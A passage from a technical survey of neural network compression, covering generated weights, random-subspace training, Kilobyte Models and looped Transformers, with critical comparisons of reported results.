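| 0.78 million | – | 1.75 |
| 0.57 million | 1.74 | – |
| 0.14 million | 2.20 | – |

With 4.8 million parameters, the frequency code scores 1.44, slightly better than an ordinary network of that size. If the score of ordinary networks improves steadily with the logarithm of their size, an ordinary network would need about 7 million parameters to match it. The code would then save around 30% of the parameters, but each prediction takes about ten times as many multiplications as in the small network, even without counting the decoding.

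One practical advantage of frequency coding is that Irie and Schmidhuber could make the code as short as they wanted without changing the network's shape. An ordinary network with 0.78 million parameters, by contrast, has room for only 16 neurons per layer, and to shrink it further they would have had to cut the embeddings too.

The code worked much better for the octopus arm because the arm's compartments have a natural order, and neighbouring ones do similar things. The hidden neurons of a language model have no such order. Training could in principle arrange them so that neighbours have similar weights, but nothing in particular favours that arrangement. Koutník and colleagues kept the lowest-frequency coefficients, whereas Irie and Schmidhuber describe the ones they kept as the highest. If that description is right, their weights changed rapidly from one neuron to the next, and the code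 was not using smoothness.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that a large language network is so redundant that a simple fixed formula can remove 90% of its parameters with little loss in performance. It is weaker evidence against generators in general, because a g-network or hypernetwork learns what kind of regularity to use, while a cosine transform has only one. The test also covers only one dataset and an older type of network that is small by current standards.

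### Transformers and language models

Recent work on Transformers mostly uses generators for a different purpose, to produce a new network quickly for each task. Fehr and Torr (2026), in *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, tested this on ARC-1D, a set of puzzles about rows of coloured cells. Three examples show a transformation, such as mirroring a pattern, and the model has to apply it to a new row. Their hypernetwork reads the examples and generates nearly all the weights of a Transformer with about 1,400 parameters. That Transformer then solves further puzzles of the same kind by itself.

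The hypernetwork has 10,156 parameters, which makes it about seven times as large as the network it generates. It is still smaller than 14 separate Transformers, one for each transformation in the experiment, which would have about 19,600 parameters in total. With a label that identified the transformation, the generated networks solved 93% of new puzzles, close to the results of separately trained networks. Without the label, they solved 57%.

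Fehr and Torr also trained ordinary Transformers on all 14 transformations together. When given the labels, a Transformer with about 10,000 parameters needed less training data than the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork needed about as much data as the separate models, so sharing a generator did not reduce the data required. Its advantage is that each network takes very little compute to run once generated.

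A generator that had learned transformations in general should also handle new ones. When Fehr and Torr left one transformation at a time out of training, the version without labels solved an average of 9% of the puzzles for the omitted transformation, compared with 0.3% for the version with labels. Most of the 9% comes from a single transformation, copying a pattern, for which it solved 96% of the puzzles. For ten of the other 13 transformations, it solved none.

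Language models have billions of weights. According to *HyperZip* (2026), generating all of them directly takes too much computation and is unstable. Current hypernetworks for language models usually generate a small correction to existing weights instead. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026), a hypernetwork reads a set of facts and produces rank-4 changes to an existing model's weights. The model's original weights were trained in the ordinary way and stay fixed.

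Generating even part of a network's weights can take a large generator. *HYPEROFA* (2025) uses hypernetworks to produce embeddings when a model learns words from new languages. For single-language models with 92 to 107 million parameters, the hypernetworks had 22 to 87 million parameters and grew as the embeddings got longer.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a follow-up to the genomic bottleneck, a stochastic version that encodes a range of likely values for each weight instead of a single one. Neither version is known to have been tested on a language model. In Diamond's *DNA to AI*, a press article about the original study, Shuvaev suggests that a phone could store a language model in compressed form and unfold it one layer at a time. This would greatly reduce the memory needed.

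Generating the weights would require extra computation. The g-network for the first MNIST layer performs 910 multiplications to produce one weight, and an ordinary language model uses each weight about once per token. At that rate, if the phone generated every layer again for every token, generating the weights would take roughly 900 times as much computation as using them. It would need less computation per token when reading a long prompt, because it could generate each layer once and apply it to all the tokens before discarding it. But it writes an answer one token at a time, so it would have to generate all the weights again for each token.

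## How few numbers need to be trained?

All the generators described so far rely on some regularity, such as smooth waves, labelled neurons or a small network that learns which patterns to produce, but a random matrix has none. If training still succeeds when a random matrix generates the weights, a well-chosen generator can't be the reason, and the length of the code roughly measures how many trained numbers the task requires.

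The method fixes random starting weights θ₀ for a network with P weights, and a random matrix A with P rows and M columns. The network runs with the weights

θ = θ₀ + Az

where z is a code of M numbers that starts at zero. At each step, the training program calculates how every weight should change, converts this into a change in z, and leaves θ₀ and A as they are. The weights can therefore reach only an M-dimensional flat slice, or subspace, of the P-dimensional space. With three weights, the slice would be a line through θ₀ for M = 1 and a plane for M = 2. A program can regenerate θ₀ and A from a random seed, so a file needs to contain only the seed and z.

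In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), Li, Farkhoor and colleagues used this to measure the difficulty of tasks. They trained networks in larger and larger subspaces and recorded the smallest M that reached 90% of the full network's performance. They called this M the intrinsic dimension.

| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dense | 199,210 | 750 |
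| MNIST | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dense | 1,055,610 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |

By this measure, balancing a pole on a cart is about 100 times easier than recognising digits. But the 90% criterion is lenient. If the full network is 98% accurate, a compressed one passes with 88.2% accuracy, even though it makes about six times as many errors.

### Why there is a threshold

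If θ₀ is a point in a room and the good weight settings form a line elsewhere in it, a random line through θ₀ will almost certainly miss the good settings, while a random plane through θ₀ will almost certainly cross them. In general, if good settings have to satisfy K independent constraints, a random M-dimensional subspace reaches a good setting once M is at least K. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a toy problem of 1,000 parameters in ten groups, where each group had to add up to a given number. Training succeeded once M reached 10. Extra parameters would not have raised the required M, because they add no constraints.

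In a real network, any setting with a low enough loss counts as a success, so the target is a region. Larsen and colleagues showed in 2022 that the threshold depends on what share of directions from θ₀ lead to this region. In high dimensions, nearly all random subspaces of the same size are alike in whether they reach it, so success goes from rare to almost certain within a narrow range of M.

The threshold depends heavily on the region's shape. For a ball of radius ρ at distance D from θ₀, it is about P(1 − ρ²/D²). If D is ten times ρ, M must be about 99% of P. M can therefore be much smaller than P only when the low-loss region is very wide in most directions and narrow in a few.

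Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, try to calculate the threshold without training at many values of M. They treat the loss around a solution as a bowl. In direction i, the bowl has curvature λᵢ, and the solution is a distance Δᵢ from θ₀. For each M, they solve the first equation for κ and put it into the second:

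M = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

remaining error = Σ κλᵢΔᵢ²/(λᵢ + κ)

The threshold is the smallest M for which the remaining error is at most twice the permitted excess loss. A direction much steeper than κ uses about one of the M numbers, and a much flatter one uses almost none.

Suppose that 128 directions are equally steep and all others are flat. Training in a random subspace of M dimensions then leaves (1 − M/128) of the starting error, so reducing the error to a tenth takes M = 115.2. In simulations by Cheng and colleagues, half of the random subspaces succeeded at about M = 114, whether the full space had 1,024 dimensions or 16,384.

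Larsen and colleagues' formula used the curvature and the total distance to the solution, but not its direction. When Cheng and colleagues kept curvature and distance fixed and turned the solution towards the steepest direction, the threshold changed by a factor of up to 37. Their own formula predicted the threshold to within 5.4% in all 30 cases.

Its practical value is less clear, because estimating the direction requires at least a short trial run and a real loss is not shaped like a bowl. For a small convolutional network, the bowl approximation gave a threshold of 431, but actual training needed at least 3,072 numbers. For a Vision Transformer, which applies the Transformer design to images, the approximation gave thresholds of 123 on CIFAR-10 and 91 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. Actual training needed five to nine times as many numbers on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. Some disagreement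 is expected, because training has to find a solution as well as have one within reach, but the approximation also ranked the two datasets in the wrong order.

### What the measured thresholds mean

The table shows the code length at which half of Cheng and colleagues' training runs succeeded. The ranges cover different kinds of random matrix.

| Network | Task | Weights | Threshold | Full network's accuracy |
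|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense network | MNIST | 6,634 | 939–1,195 | 92.6% |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 19,466 | 3,072–6,144 | 61.3% |
| Vision Transformer | CIFAR-10 | 1.81 million | about 385–600 | 35.6% |
| Vision Transformer | CIFAR-100 | 1.82 million | about 3,100–3,300 | 14.3% |
| bert-tiny, already pretrained | Sentiment of film reviews | 413,314 adapted | 1,792–2,560 | 76.8% |

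A run counted as successful if its training loss came within 0.05 of the full network's. The Vision Transformer's thresholds are less impressive than they look, because the full model scored only 35.6% on CIFAR-10 (last column), which is very low and easy to match. It improved substantially when Cheng and colleagues trained it more carefully. So did ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million weights. ResNet-18's first threshold on CIFAR-10 was about 6,000, but no code length in the original experiment was enough to match the better-trained reference.

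The number needed also depends on the training method, so an "intrinsic" dimension is partly a property of the experiment. On the small convolutional network, plain gradient descent with momentum needed 1.6 to 2 times as many numbers as AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) also stresses that such estimates depend on the optimiser and the permitted loss.

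Cheng and colleagues' best evidence is a separate test on ResNet-18, in which the compressed and full networks had the same data, number of passes and tuning effort. The compressed network had 1,048,576 trained numbers, or 9.4% of the weights, and reached 90.3% on CIFAR-10, while the full one reached 90.0%. But the test didn't include an ordinary network with a million parameters, and the full one may simply have been larger than necessary. In Ha and colleagues' hypernetwork experiments, an ordinary image network with 0.56 million parameters reached 93.3%, although with a different design and training recipe.

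Random directions are also not the best ones. In small networks with ten inputs, *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* finds that pruned and fine-tuned networks often reach a low loss with fewer parameters than random subspaces need. Pruning chooses its directions based on a trained network. Drawing a new random matrix at every training step can improve both accuracy and speed, according to Zhang's survey of earlier work. But the final weights then depend on the numbers trained at every step, so the short code is lost.

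Computing the weights as Az adds computation to training. With an ordinary random matrix, it takes M multiplications per weight, which would total about 150 million per step for Li and colleagues' dense MNIST network. Structured matrices need far fewer multiplications, but they were often slower at the sizes Cheng and colleagues tested.

### Bending the subspace

PRANC (2022) stores a network as a weighted sum of random networks, each regenerated from a seed, so it also searches a flat subspace. *MCNC* (Thrash, Abbasi and colleagues, 2025) uses a curved one, which can pass close to more of the surrounding space. Similarly, a string wound around a ball comes close to every part of its surface, while a straight string touches it at only one point. MCNC divides the weights into chunks and gives each chunk a short code and a scale. A fixed random network with sine functions turns the code into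 a direction in the space of that chunk's weights, and the scale sets how far to move in that direction.

Thrash and colleagues trained Vision Transformers from scratch on 100 classes of ImageNet. These are the results for ViT-Ti, the smaller of two models, whose full version reached 83.5%:

| Size relative to the full model | Best pruning method | MCNC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| 20% | 76.1% | 77.1% |
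| 10% | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| 1% | 30.6% | 52.9% |

MCNC is clearly better than pruning at extreme compression. A pruned network's size includes the positions of its remaining weights, so at 10% of the original size it keeps only 6.7% of the weights.

The larger model, ViT-S, has about four times as many parameters as ViT-Ti, so compressing it to a quarter of its size allows a rough comparison at equal parameter counts. The compressed ViT-S reached 82.7%, slightly less than the 83.5% of the ordinary ViT-Ti, which also needs only about a quarter as much computation to run. At this size, a developer would do better to train the small model directly.

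### Mapping Networks

The most striking claims come from Sen and Mukherjee (2026), in *Mapping Networks*. Their generator is a fixed random layer followed by a nonlinear function, and the code also slightly shifts the layer's fixed weights. Sen and Mukherjee report that a few thousand trained numbers can do better than half a million:

| Network | Trained numbers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
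| Ordinary | 537,994 | 99.32% | 92.89% |
| Generated from one code | 2,072 | 99.56% | 93.91% |
| Generated from one code per layer | 4,078 | 99.67% | 94.83% |

To turn 2,072 numbers into 537,994 weights, the fixed layer needs about 1.1 billion entries, which the computer must store or regenerate.

Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, is a harder test because the network has to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The ordinary network had 1,734,803 parameters and the generated one had 8,192. The generated network had higher pixel accuracy (97.9% versus 93.2%) but a lower average overlap score (0.462 versus 0.496). The overlap score divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area, then averages over classes, so a rare class counts as much as the road. The generated network probably did better on large, common areas and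 worse on some rare classes, which would fit Feldman's argument that compression mostly harms rare groups.

The comparison on Fashion-MNIST has a more basic problem. Sen and Mukherjee trained the generated network with three additional penalties, one of which discourages large changes in the output when the code changes slightly. In a test on a smaller network with 108,618 weights, they also tried leaving the penalties out. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Kilobyte Models*, trained a nearly identical network with 105,866 weights, also without them. The two sets of results on Fashion-MNIST agree closely:

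| Training | Sen and Mukherjee | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.40% | 91.06% |
| 2,048 numbers, no penalties | 87.88% | 87.80% |
| 2,048 numbers, with penalties | 91.88% | – |

With the same training objective, the short code does worse than the full network. The penalties add four points to the short code's score, but nobody has tested whether similar penalties would help the full network as much. On Dhayalkar's larger network, which has 538,081 weights, the gap without penalties was wider, with the short code at 86.9% and the full network at 92.5%.

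The reported gains on air pollution forecasts look similarly doubtful. Sen and Mukherjee's ordinary LSTM had an average squared error of 0.0035, and training only 64 numbers lowered it to 0.0019. Dhayalkar repeated the experiment with an ordinary LSTM of almost the same size and got an error of only 0.00056, so the original baseline was probably undertrained. In the repeat, training 64 numbers gave a higher error than the ordinary LSTM, 0.00071.

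Neither paper compares the code with an ordinary network of about 2,000 parameters. Sen and Mukherjee's closest comparisons are a pruned network with 10,862 weights and a low-rank one with 35,914. The test would have been easy to run, because a convolutional network with layers of 8 and 16 small filters, whose outputs are averaged before the final layer, has only 1,418 parameters.

### A network in two kilobytes

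Dhayalkar is mainly interested in file size. A Kilobyte Model consists of a seed, a code rounded to a few bits per number, and a scale for undoing the rounding. If the code has M numbers of b bits each, the model takes Mb/8 + 12 bytes, plus any normalisation parameters, which the file stores separately. For 4,096 numbers at 4 bits, that is 2,060 bytes.

Dhayalkar used such a file to generate the network with 105,866 weights, which then reached 98.6% accuracy on MNIST. Storing the ordinary network's weights at 4 bits took 52,965 bytes and gave 98.7%. The code has to be trained with rounding. On the larger network, rounding a finished code to 4 bits gave 96.2%, and a little further training with rounding raised this to 98.5%.

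This is real compression, because storing MNIST's 60,000 training labels one by one would take about 25 kB, and the file is only 2 kB. But some of the regularity comes from the network's convolutional design, which the file doesn't include.

Harder tasks need longer codes. On Covertype, where a network predicts the type of forest from 54 measurements of the terrain, a large ordinary network with about a million parameters reached 96.1% accuracy. A code of 16,384 numbers reached 91.0% at full precision and 86.6% at 4 bits, where it made more than three times as many errors as the large network. Dhayalkar compared these codes only with rounded versions of the large network, although an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons would also fit within 16,384 parameters.

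### Adapting a pretrained model

θ₀ was random in every experiment so far except the one with bert-tiny. When θ₀ is a pretrained model, very short codes can be enough. Training 200 numbers brought RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, to 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance at recognising paraphrases. According to Zhang's survey, larger pretrained models can need fewer trained numbers than small ones.

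LoRA, the most widely used method of this kind, keeps each weight matrix fixed and adds a trained low-rank matrix UV. At rank 1, the correction to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix takes 2,000 trained numbers. NOLA goes lower by building U and V from seeded random matrices and training only the coefficients. Dhayalkar compared several methods for adapting ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, to recognise 37 breeds of cats and dogs:

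| Method | Trained numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 23.6 million | 91.4% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 82,000 | 92.3% |
| Random subspace | 8,192 | 88.7% |
| Random subspace | 2,048 | 74.3% |

At 4 bits per number, the 8,192-number code takes up about 4 kB and still gives 88.4%. This does not necessarily mean that the other 94 MB of the model are mostly redundant, or that a similar code could have replaced them from the beginning.

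This doesn't follow, because the 4 kB are useless without the 94 MB. A seed can regenerate a random θ₀ but not a pretrained one, so the full description of the adapted model is the pretrained weights plus the code. In the geometric picture, pretraining has already satisfied most of the constraints. The new solution is close to θ₀, and only a few steep directions still need correcting.

Fine-tuning also requires learning much less. The pet dataset has 3,680 training images, each labeled with one of 37 breeds. Each label takes 5.2 bits, so all the labels together take 2.4 kB, which is less than the 4 kB code trained on them. The pretrained weights already encode fur, ears and faces, so the code only has to connect those features to breeds.

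Pretraining has to supply that knowledge, which for a language model includes many unrelated facts. By the counting bound, a 4 kB code could hold at most about 3,300 unrelated ten-bit answers. A direct test would be to pretrain a language model from random weights through a short code. The largest network Cheng and colleagues trained from scratch this way was ResNet-18, which needed a million numbers to match full training on CIFAR-10.

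## Can one block of layers, run repeatedly, replace many different ones?

Looping is probably the simplest compressed encoding for a language model, and researchers have trained looped models at a far larger scale than random codes. The code is the weights of one block of layers, and the generator simply copies that block r times. A looped Transformer usually has three parts:

1. A few opening layers turn each token into a list of numbers, the model's internal state.
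2. A shared block of layers updates this state r times, using the same weights on every pass.
3. A few closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

The Universal Transformer of 2018 applied one layer repeatedly, and ALBERT shared weights between layers to make a language model smaller. Both are early examples in *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues saw only slight effects when they reused layers, and newer work measures these effects more precisely.

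### What one more pass is worth

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) compared models that all run 20 layers per token. The ordinary model has 16 different layers between its two opening and two closing layers. The looped models replace those 16 with a block of eight layers run twice, four layers run four times, or two layers run eight times. At the same width, all four designs need nearly the same computation per token.

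They trained 116 models at six compute budgets, the largest about 50 times the smallest. They then replaced the parameter count N in the Chinchilla formula with an effective count:

L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N_once is the number of parameters in the opening and closing layers, and N_rec is the number in the shared block. The exponent φ determines how much repetition adds. If φ is 0, r^φ is always 1, so running the block again adds nothing. If φ is 1, a block that runs r times is equivalent to r different blocks.

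The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Doubling the number of passes therefore multiplies the block's value by about 1.4 but doubles its computation. Fixing φ at 0 fitted the results better than fixing it at 1, so treating repeated layers as new ones would be a larger mistake than assuming that repeats add nothing.

For models of width 640, the opening and closing layers have about 19.7 million parameters. With four passes, the shared block has 20.5 million. Under the formula, this is equivalent to 20.5 million × 4^0.46, or 38.7 million, which brings the total to about 58 million. The same calculation gives the other rows.

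| Passes | Trained parameters | Effective parameters | Computation relative to an ordinary model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 98 million | 98 million | 1× |
| 2 | 60 million | 75 million | 1.3× |
| 4 | 40 million | 58 million | 1.7× |
| 8 | 30 million | 47 million | 2.2× |

Running the block four times saves about 31% of the parameters compared with an ordinary model that reaches the same loss on the same data, but requires about 70% more computation. The proportions are the same at larger sizes. A looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

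When Schwethelm and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, the looped models' loss was always higher. The gap was 0.03 to 0.06 nats for two passes, 0.05 to 0.08 for four, and 0.09 to 0.12 for eight. They also trained one larger pair with about 20 times their highest budget. The gap for four passes was 0.061 nats, so it did not change noticeably with scale.

Looping makes more sense when memory is scarce. In a wider version of the same design, eight passes reduce the memory for weights from 2.55 GB to 0.98 GB, with less than 5% more computation per token. Repeating layers may also add less time than the extra computation suggests. In an iPhone 13 test described by Le and colleagues, a 30-layer model with 125 million parameters took 15.6 milliseconds per run. Applying every layer twice raised this to only 16.0 milliseconds, whereas a model with 60 different layers took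 29.0. The phone probably spent most of its time loading weights, which it had to do only once per layer. Applying the layers twice also raised average accuracy on common-sense questions from 46.3% to 47.0%.

### Better and worse loops

The exponent of 0.46 was measured for one design and training recipe, and changing either can change it. Training normally traces the error back through every pass of the block. Truncated backpropagation, a common shortcut, traces it through only the later passes, in this case the last half. This saved about 30% of the computation per token, which Schwethelm and colleagues used to train on more text. The loss fell because of the extra text, but φ dropped from 0.45 (the baseline for this smaller set of runs) to 0.38, meaning each extra pass had become less useful.

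Hyperconnections, by contrast, raised φ to 0.65. They keep two copies of the state and learn how to mix them between passes, which adds only 32 parameters to a four-pass model. With this higher φ, the four-pass model's effective size at width 640 would rise from 58 million to about 68 million parameters. Some two-pass models matched or beat the ordinary ones at equal compute. However, the ordinary models in this comparison did not use hyperconnections, though they could have, so 0.65 probably overstates the value of looping.

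Bad training settings can make looping look worse than it is. Each layer, or each pass through a looped block, adds an update to the state. Different layers add updates in nearly unrelated directions, so their sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers. A looped block adds similar updates every time, so its sum grows in proportion to the number of passes. After 64 updates of equal size, the total is about 8 times one update with different layers and up to 64 times with a looped block.

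Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-μP*, therefore divide each update by the number of passes. With this correction, the best learning rate for their smallest model remained the best for up to eight passes. With three other scaling rules, the best learning rate shifted and the lowest loss was higher. A poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain Schwethelm and colleagues' result, because they tuned it separately for looped and ordinary models and found nearly the same best value.

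*Parcae* addresses a related instability. Part of each pass multiplies the state by a matrix, and any factor above 1 compounds, so a factor of 1.1 grows to 4.6 after 16 passes. Parcae restricts these factors to between 0 and 1. In one test, it trained successfully at all five learning rates, while the earlier design did so only at the lowest rate.

**Sharing only part of a layer.** Jaggi (2026), in *Tying the Loop*, tested which parts of a layer need their own weights. The models were mixtures of experts, in which a small router selects a few of many subnetworks, called experts, for each token. The ordinary 32-layer model had 488 million parameters. In the looped versions, two sets of layer weights served all 28 middle layers:

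| Shared in the middle layers | Parameters | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, attention and router | 121 million | 0.121 |
| Experts and attention | 121 million | 0.116 |
| Experts only | 148 million | 0.058 |

Separate routers barely helped, but separate attention weights halved the penalty. Attention determines which earlier tokens each token draws information from, so the same experts receive different inputs at each layer. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, sharing experts among groups of four layers removed up to 52% of all parameters with almost no loss of quality. When Jaggi used the saved parameters for additional experts, the models did better than ordinary ones with the same total number of parameters.

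**Different numbers of passes.** Mixture-of-Recursions, also in Le and colleagues' survey, decides for each token whether to run the block again. Trained on 20 billion tokens, its two-pass version had a loss of 2.775, compared with 2.782 for an ordinary model, and used about 25% less computation in the forward pass. A version that always ran the block twice had a loss of 2.808. A looped model can therefore achieve lower loss than an ordinary model with less computation, but part of the improvement comes from the routing, which also works without shared weights.

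### Why Parcae's results look better

According to Jaggi, a Parcae model with 770 million parameters matches an ordinary one with 1.3 billion trained on the same data. This seems much better than a 410-million-parameter model matching one with 580 million, mostly because the models make different numbers of passes and the researchers kept different things equal.

Schwethelm and colleagues kept computation equal by removing layers as the number of passes increased. *Parcae* instead keeps parameters and data equal and lets computation grow. Its models have as many different layers as the ordinary ones, but the middle third run repeatedly. With eight passes, as in several of its tests, a model runs 3.3 times as many layers as an ordinary model of the same size, so a 770-million-parameter model needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary one with 2.6 billion parameters.

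Schwethelm and colleagues' formula gives a similar result for this design. If two thirds of the parameters count once and one third count 8^0.46 times, the effective size is

770 million × (2/3 + 2.6/3) ≈ 1.2 billion

This is close to the reported 1.3 billion, even though φ comes from a different design and the calculation ignores the embedding table. The two studies therefore roughly agree on the value of a pass. The Parcae model is a reasonable choice if memory is fixed, but an ordinary model would be better if compute is fixed.

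Even the memory advantage is limited, because a Transformer stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation, and a looped model stores a separate set for each pass. Schwethelm and colleagues calculated that, with a model of about 1.1 billion parameters, an 80 GB chip could hold 105 conversations of 4,000 tokens, but only 16 if the model kept all its layers and ran the middle ones eight times.

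### A ceiling on the gain

Schwethelm and colleagues' formula has no upper limit, since r^φ keeps growing with r. They describe it as an approximation for small numbers of passes. A team at Meta, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, proposed a formula in which the gain levels off:

N_eff = N + κ₁·N_loop·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂))

N is the model's parameter count, N_loop is the number of parameters in the shared block, and R is the number of passes. With one pass, the last term is zero. As the number of passes grows, the term approaches κ₁·N_loop, which is the most that looping can add. κ₂ determines how quickly the term approaches this limit.

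The Meta team fitted three versions of the law to part of their results and used each one to predict the rest. In the linear version, every pass counts as a new block. The table shows the typical error in predicted loss.

| Runs left out of the fit | Linear | Power law (r^φ) | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 passes | 0.257 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Largest model size | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| Most training data | 0.088 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

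The bounded formula has one more free constant than the power law, which would help it fit known results but not necessarily predict new ones. Its advantage at 16 passes is good evidence that the gain flattens, but it does not prove a strict limit, because no run went beyond 16 passes.

For ordinary looped models without experts, κ₁ was 0.37 and κ₂ was 1.40. With these values, looping would never add the equivalent of more than 37% of the block's parameters. After four passes, the block counts as 1.3 times its size, compared with 1.9 in Schwethelm and colleagues' formula. The reason for the difference is unclear. The Meta models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, about five times the Chinchilla ratio, and the two teams used different data and optimisers.

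Mixtures of experts gain more from looping, because the router can select different experts on each pass. In the Meta models with the equivalent of eight experts per layer and one active, a token used 1.7 times as many experts over eight passes as in one. If a quarter of a model's parameters are active, the fitted limit rises from 37% to about 58% of the block's active parameters.

The Meta team also used the law to choose designs for a fixed training budget. With 3 GB for the weights, the predicted best model made two passes. With 10 GB, it had more experts and did not loop.

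After training, developers can increase the number of passes some looped models run without adding parameters. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, was trained on 800 billion tokens with varying numbers of passes. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, it scored 58.5% with 8 passes, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. Going from 16 to 32 passes nearly halved the speed and added only half a percentage point. The loss of Parcae models likewise stops improving at about the average number of passes used in training, so a developer cannot train with a few passes and expect steady gains from many more.

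### Reasoning and knowledge

Loss may be the wrong measure if looping helps some abilities more than others. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, argue that many reasoning problems need many steps but few parameters, because the steps repeat. They trained small Transformers to add up to 32 three-digit numbers and give only the final answer. These are the results for 32 numbers:

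| Model | Relative parameters | Relative computation | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 different layers | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 1 layer, run once | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 different layers, run once | 2 | 2 | 38.8% |
| 1 layer, run 12 times | 1 | 12 | 99.6% |

Here, one layer run repeatedly does almost as well as twelve different ones. Similarly, on artificial maths problems that required several linked calculations, one layer run eight times solved 73.2%, the same as eight different layers. One layer run once solved 24.5%.

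Language contains both regular procedures and unrelated facts, so the results are less clear. Saunshi and colleagues trained a model with 24 different layers and another with a block of 12 layers that ran twice, each on 250 billion tokens. The looped model had half as many layers to store but averaged 34.3% on maths word problems, against 29.3% for the ordinary one. However, its perplexity was worse (7.90 against 7.40). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the looped model's loss was about 0.065 nats higher, close to the gap Schwethelm and colleagues found for two passes.

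The five-point advantage did not hold for smaller blocks. The looped model with eight different layers scored 0.9 points lower than the same 24-layer model, the one with six scored 0.5 points higher, and the one with four scored 4.5 points lower. All three did better than ordinary models with the same number of layers, each run once. It is fair to conclude that looping preserves maths ability better than it preserves loss, but not that it reliably improves maths ability at equal computation.

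Schwethelm and colleagues also fitted φ to separate groups of tasks. It was 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for questions about a passage in the prompt, so repetition is worth more when the prompt contains the information the model needs. For maths and simple reasoning tasks, random variation between training runs was too large to estimate φ. The models were small, and training them on more reasoning problems might reveal a difference.

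At trillion-token scale, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a looped mixture of experts with 1.3 billion parameters and an ordinary one with 2.9 billion, using the same amount of compute for each.

| | Looped, five passes | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.3 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Training tokens | about 3 trillion | about 6 trillion |
| Computation per token in use | 1.8× | 1× |
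| Average of two reasoning tests | 36.5% | 36.4% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 27.0% | 39.8% |
| Average of all 14 tests | 46.9% | 50.2% |

The looped model matches a model more than twice its size on reasoning but does much worse on facts. Its smaller number of parameters may not be the only cause, because it was also trained on half as much text, and therefore on fewer facts. The two models used the same amount of compute in training, but the looped model needs more each time it runs.

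*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, match models with up to 12 billion on a range of benchmarks. Jaggi more cautiously equates them to models with 4 and 8 billion. Each Ouro model makes four passes through its layers, so the larger one needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. Ouro therefore saves a great deal of memory but probably little or no computation. The comparison models had different training data and recipes, so this is weaker evidence about looping than a controlled experiment would be.

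Ouro's controlled tests support the distinction between reasoning and knowledge. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per parameter when they memorised artificial facts, but the looped models were better at combining facts. This agrees with the counting bound. Running a block again can perform another step of a calculation, but it cannot retrieve an unrelated fact that the weights don't contain.

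There is also a theoretical argument for the reasoning advantage. Language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model can reproduce T such steps in T passes without writing them out. But Le and colleagues point out that the construction also adds token positions and attention heads and widens the state. The proof shows that a suitable looped model exists, but not that looping alone provides the ability or that training would produce such a model.

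### Loops for images and 3D scenes

*Loo-P beyond Language* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested looping on four tasks at equal computation per use. Its recipe adjusts how strongly attention and the other parts of the block change the state on each pass, without adding parameters. Every looped model in the table runs its shared block four times.

| Task | Parameters saved | Measure | Ordinary | Looped |
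|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 45% | Loss, lower is better | 2.532 | 2.568 |
| 3D reconstruction from photographs | 35% | Accuracy of camera positions | 74.6% | 77.7% |
| Images from text | 45% | Following the prompt (GenEval) | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| Images from a class label | 36% | Distance from real images (FID), lower is better | 2.26 | 2.75 |

Looping was better for 3D reconstruction, mixed for text-to-image generation, and worse for the other two tasks. In text-to-image generation, the looped model followed prompts slightly better, but the ordinary model's images were closer to real ones overall, with a distance of 26.3 against 27.6. In language, a simple loop without the recipe had a loss of 2.614, so the recipe removed more than half, but not all, of the loss that looping added.

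Xu and colleagues suggest that sharing works well when each stage can improve the result in the same way, as when a 3D model repeatedly corrects its estimate of the camera positions. Language may need more distinct operations, because the model must interpret a long context and choose among 32,000 possible tokens at every position. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and the tasks also differ in data, design and training objective.

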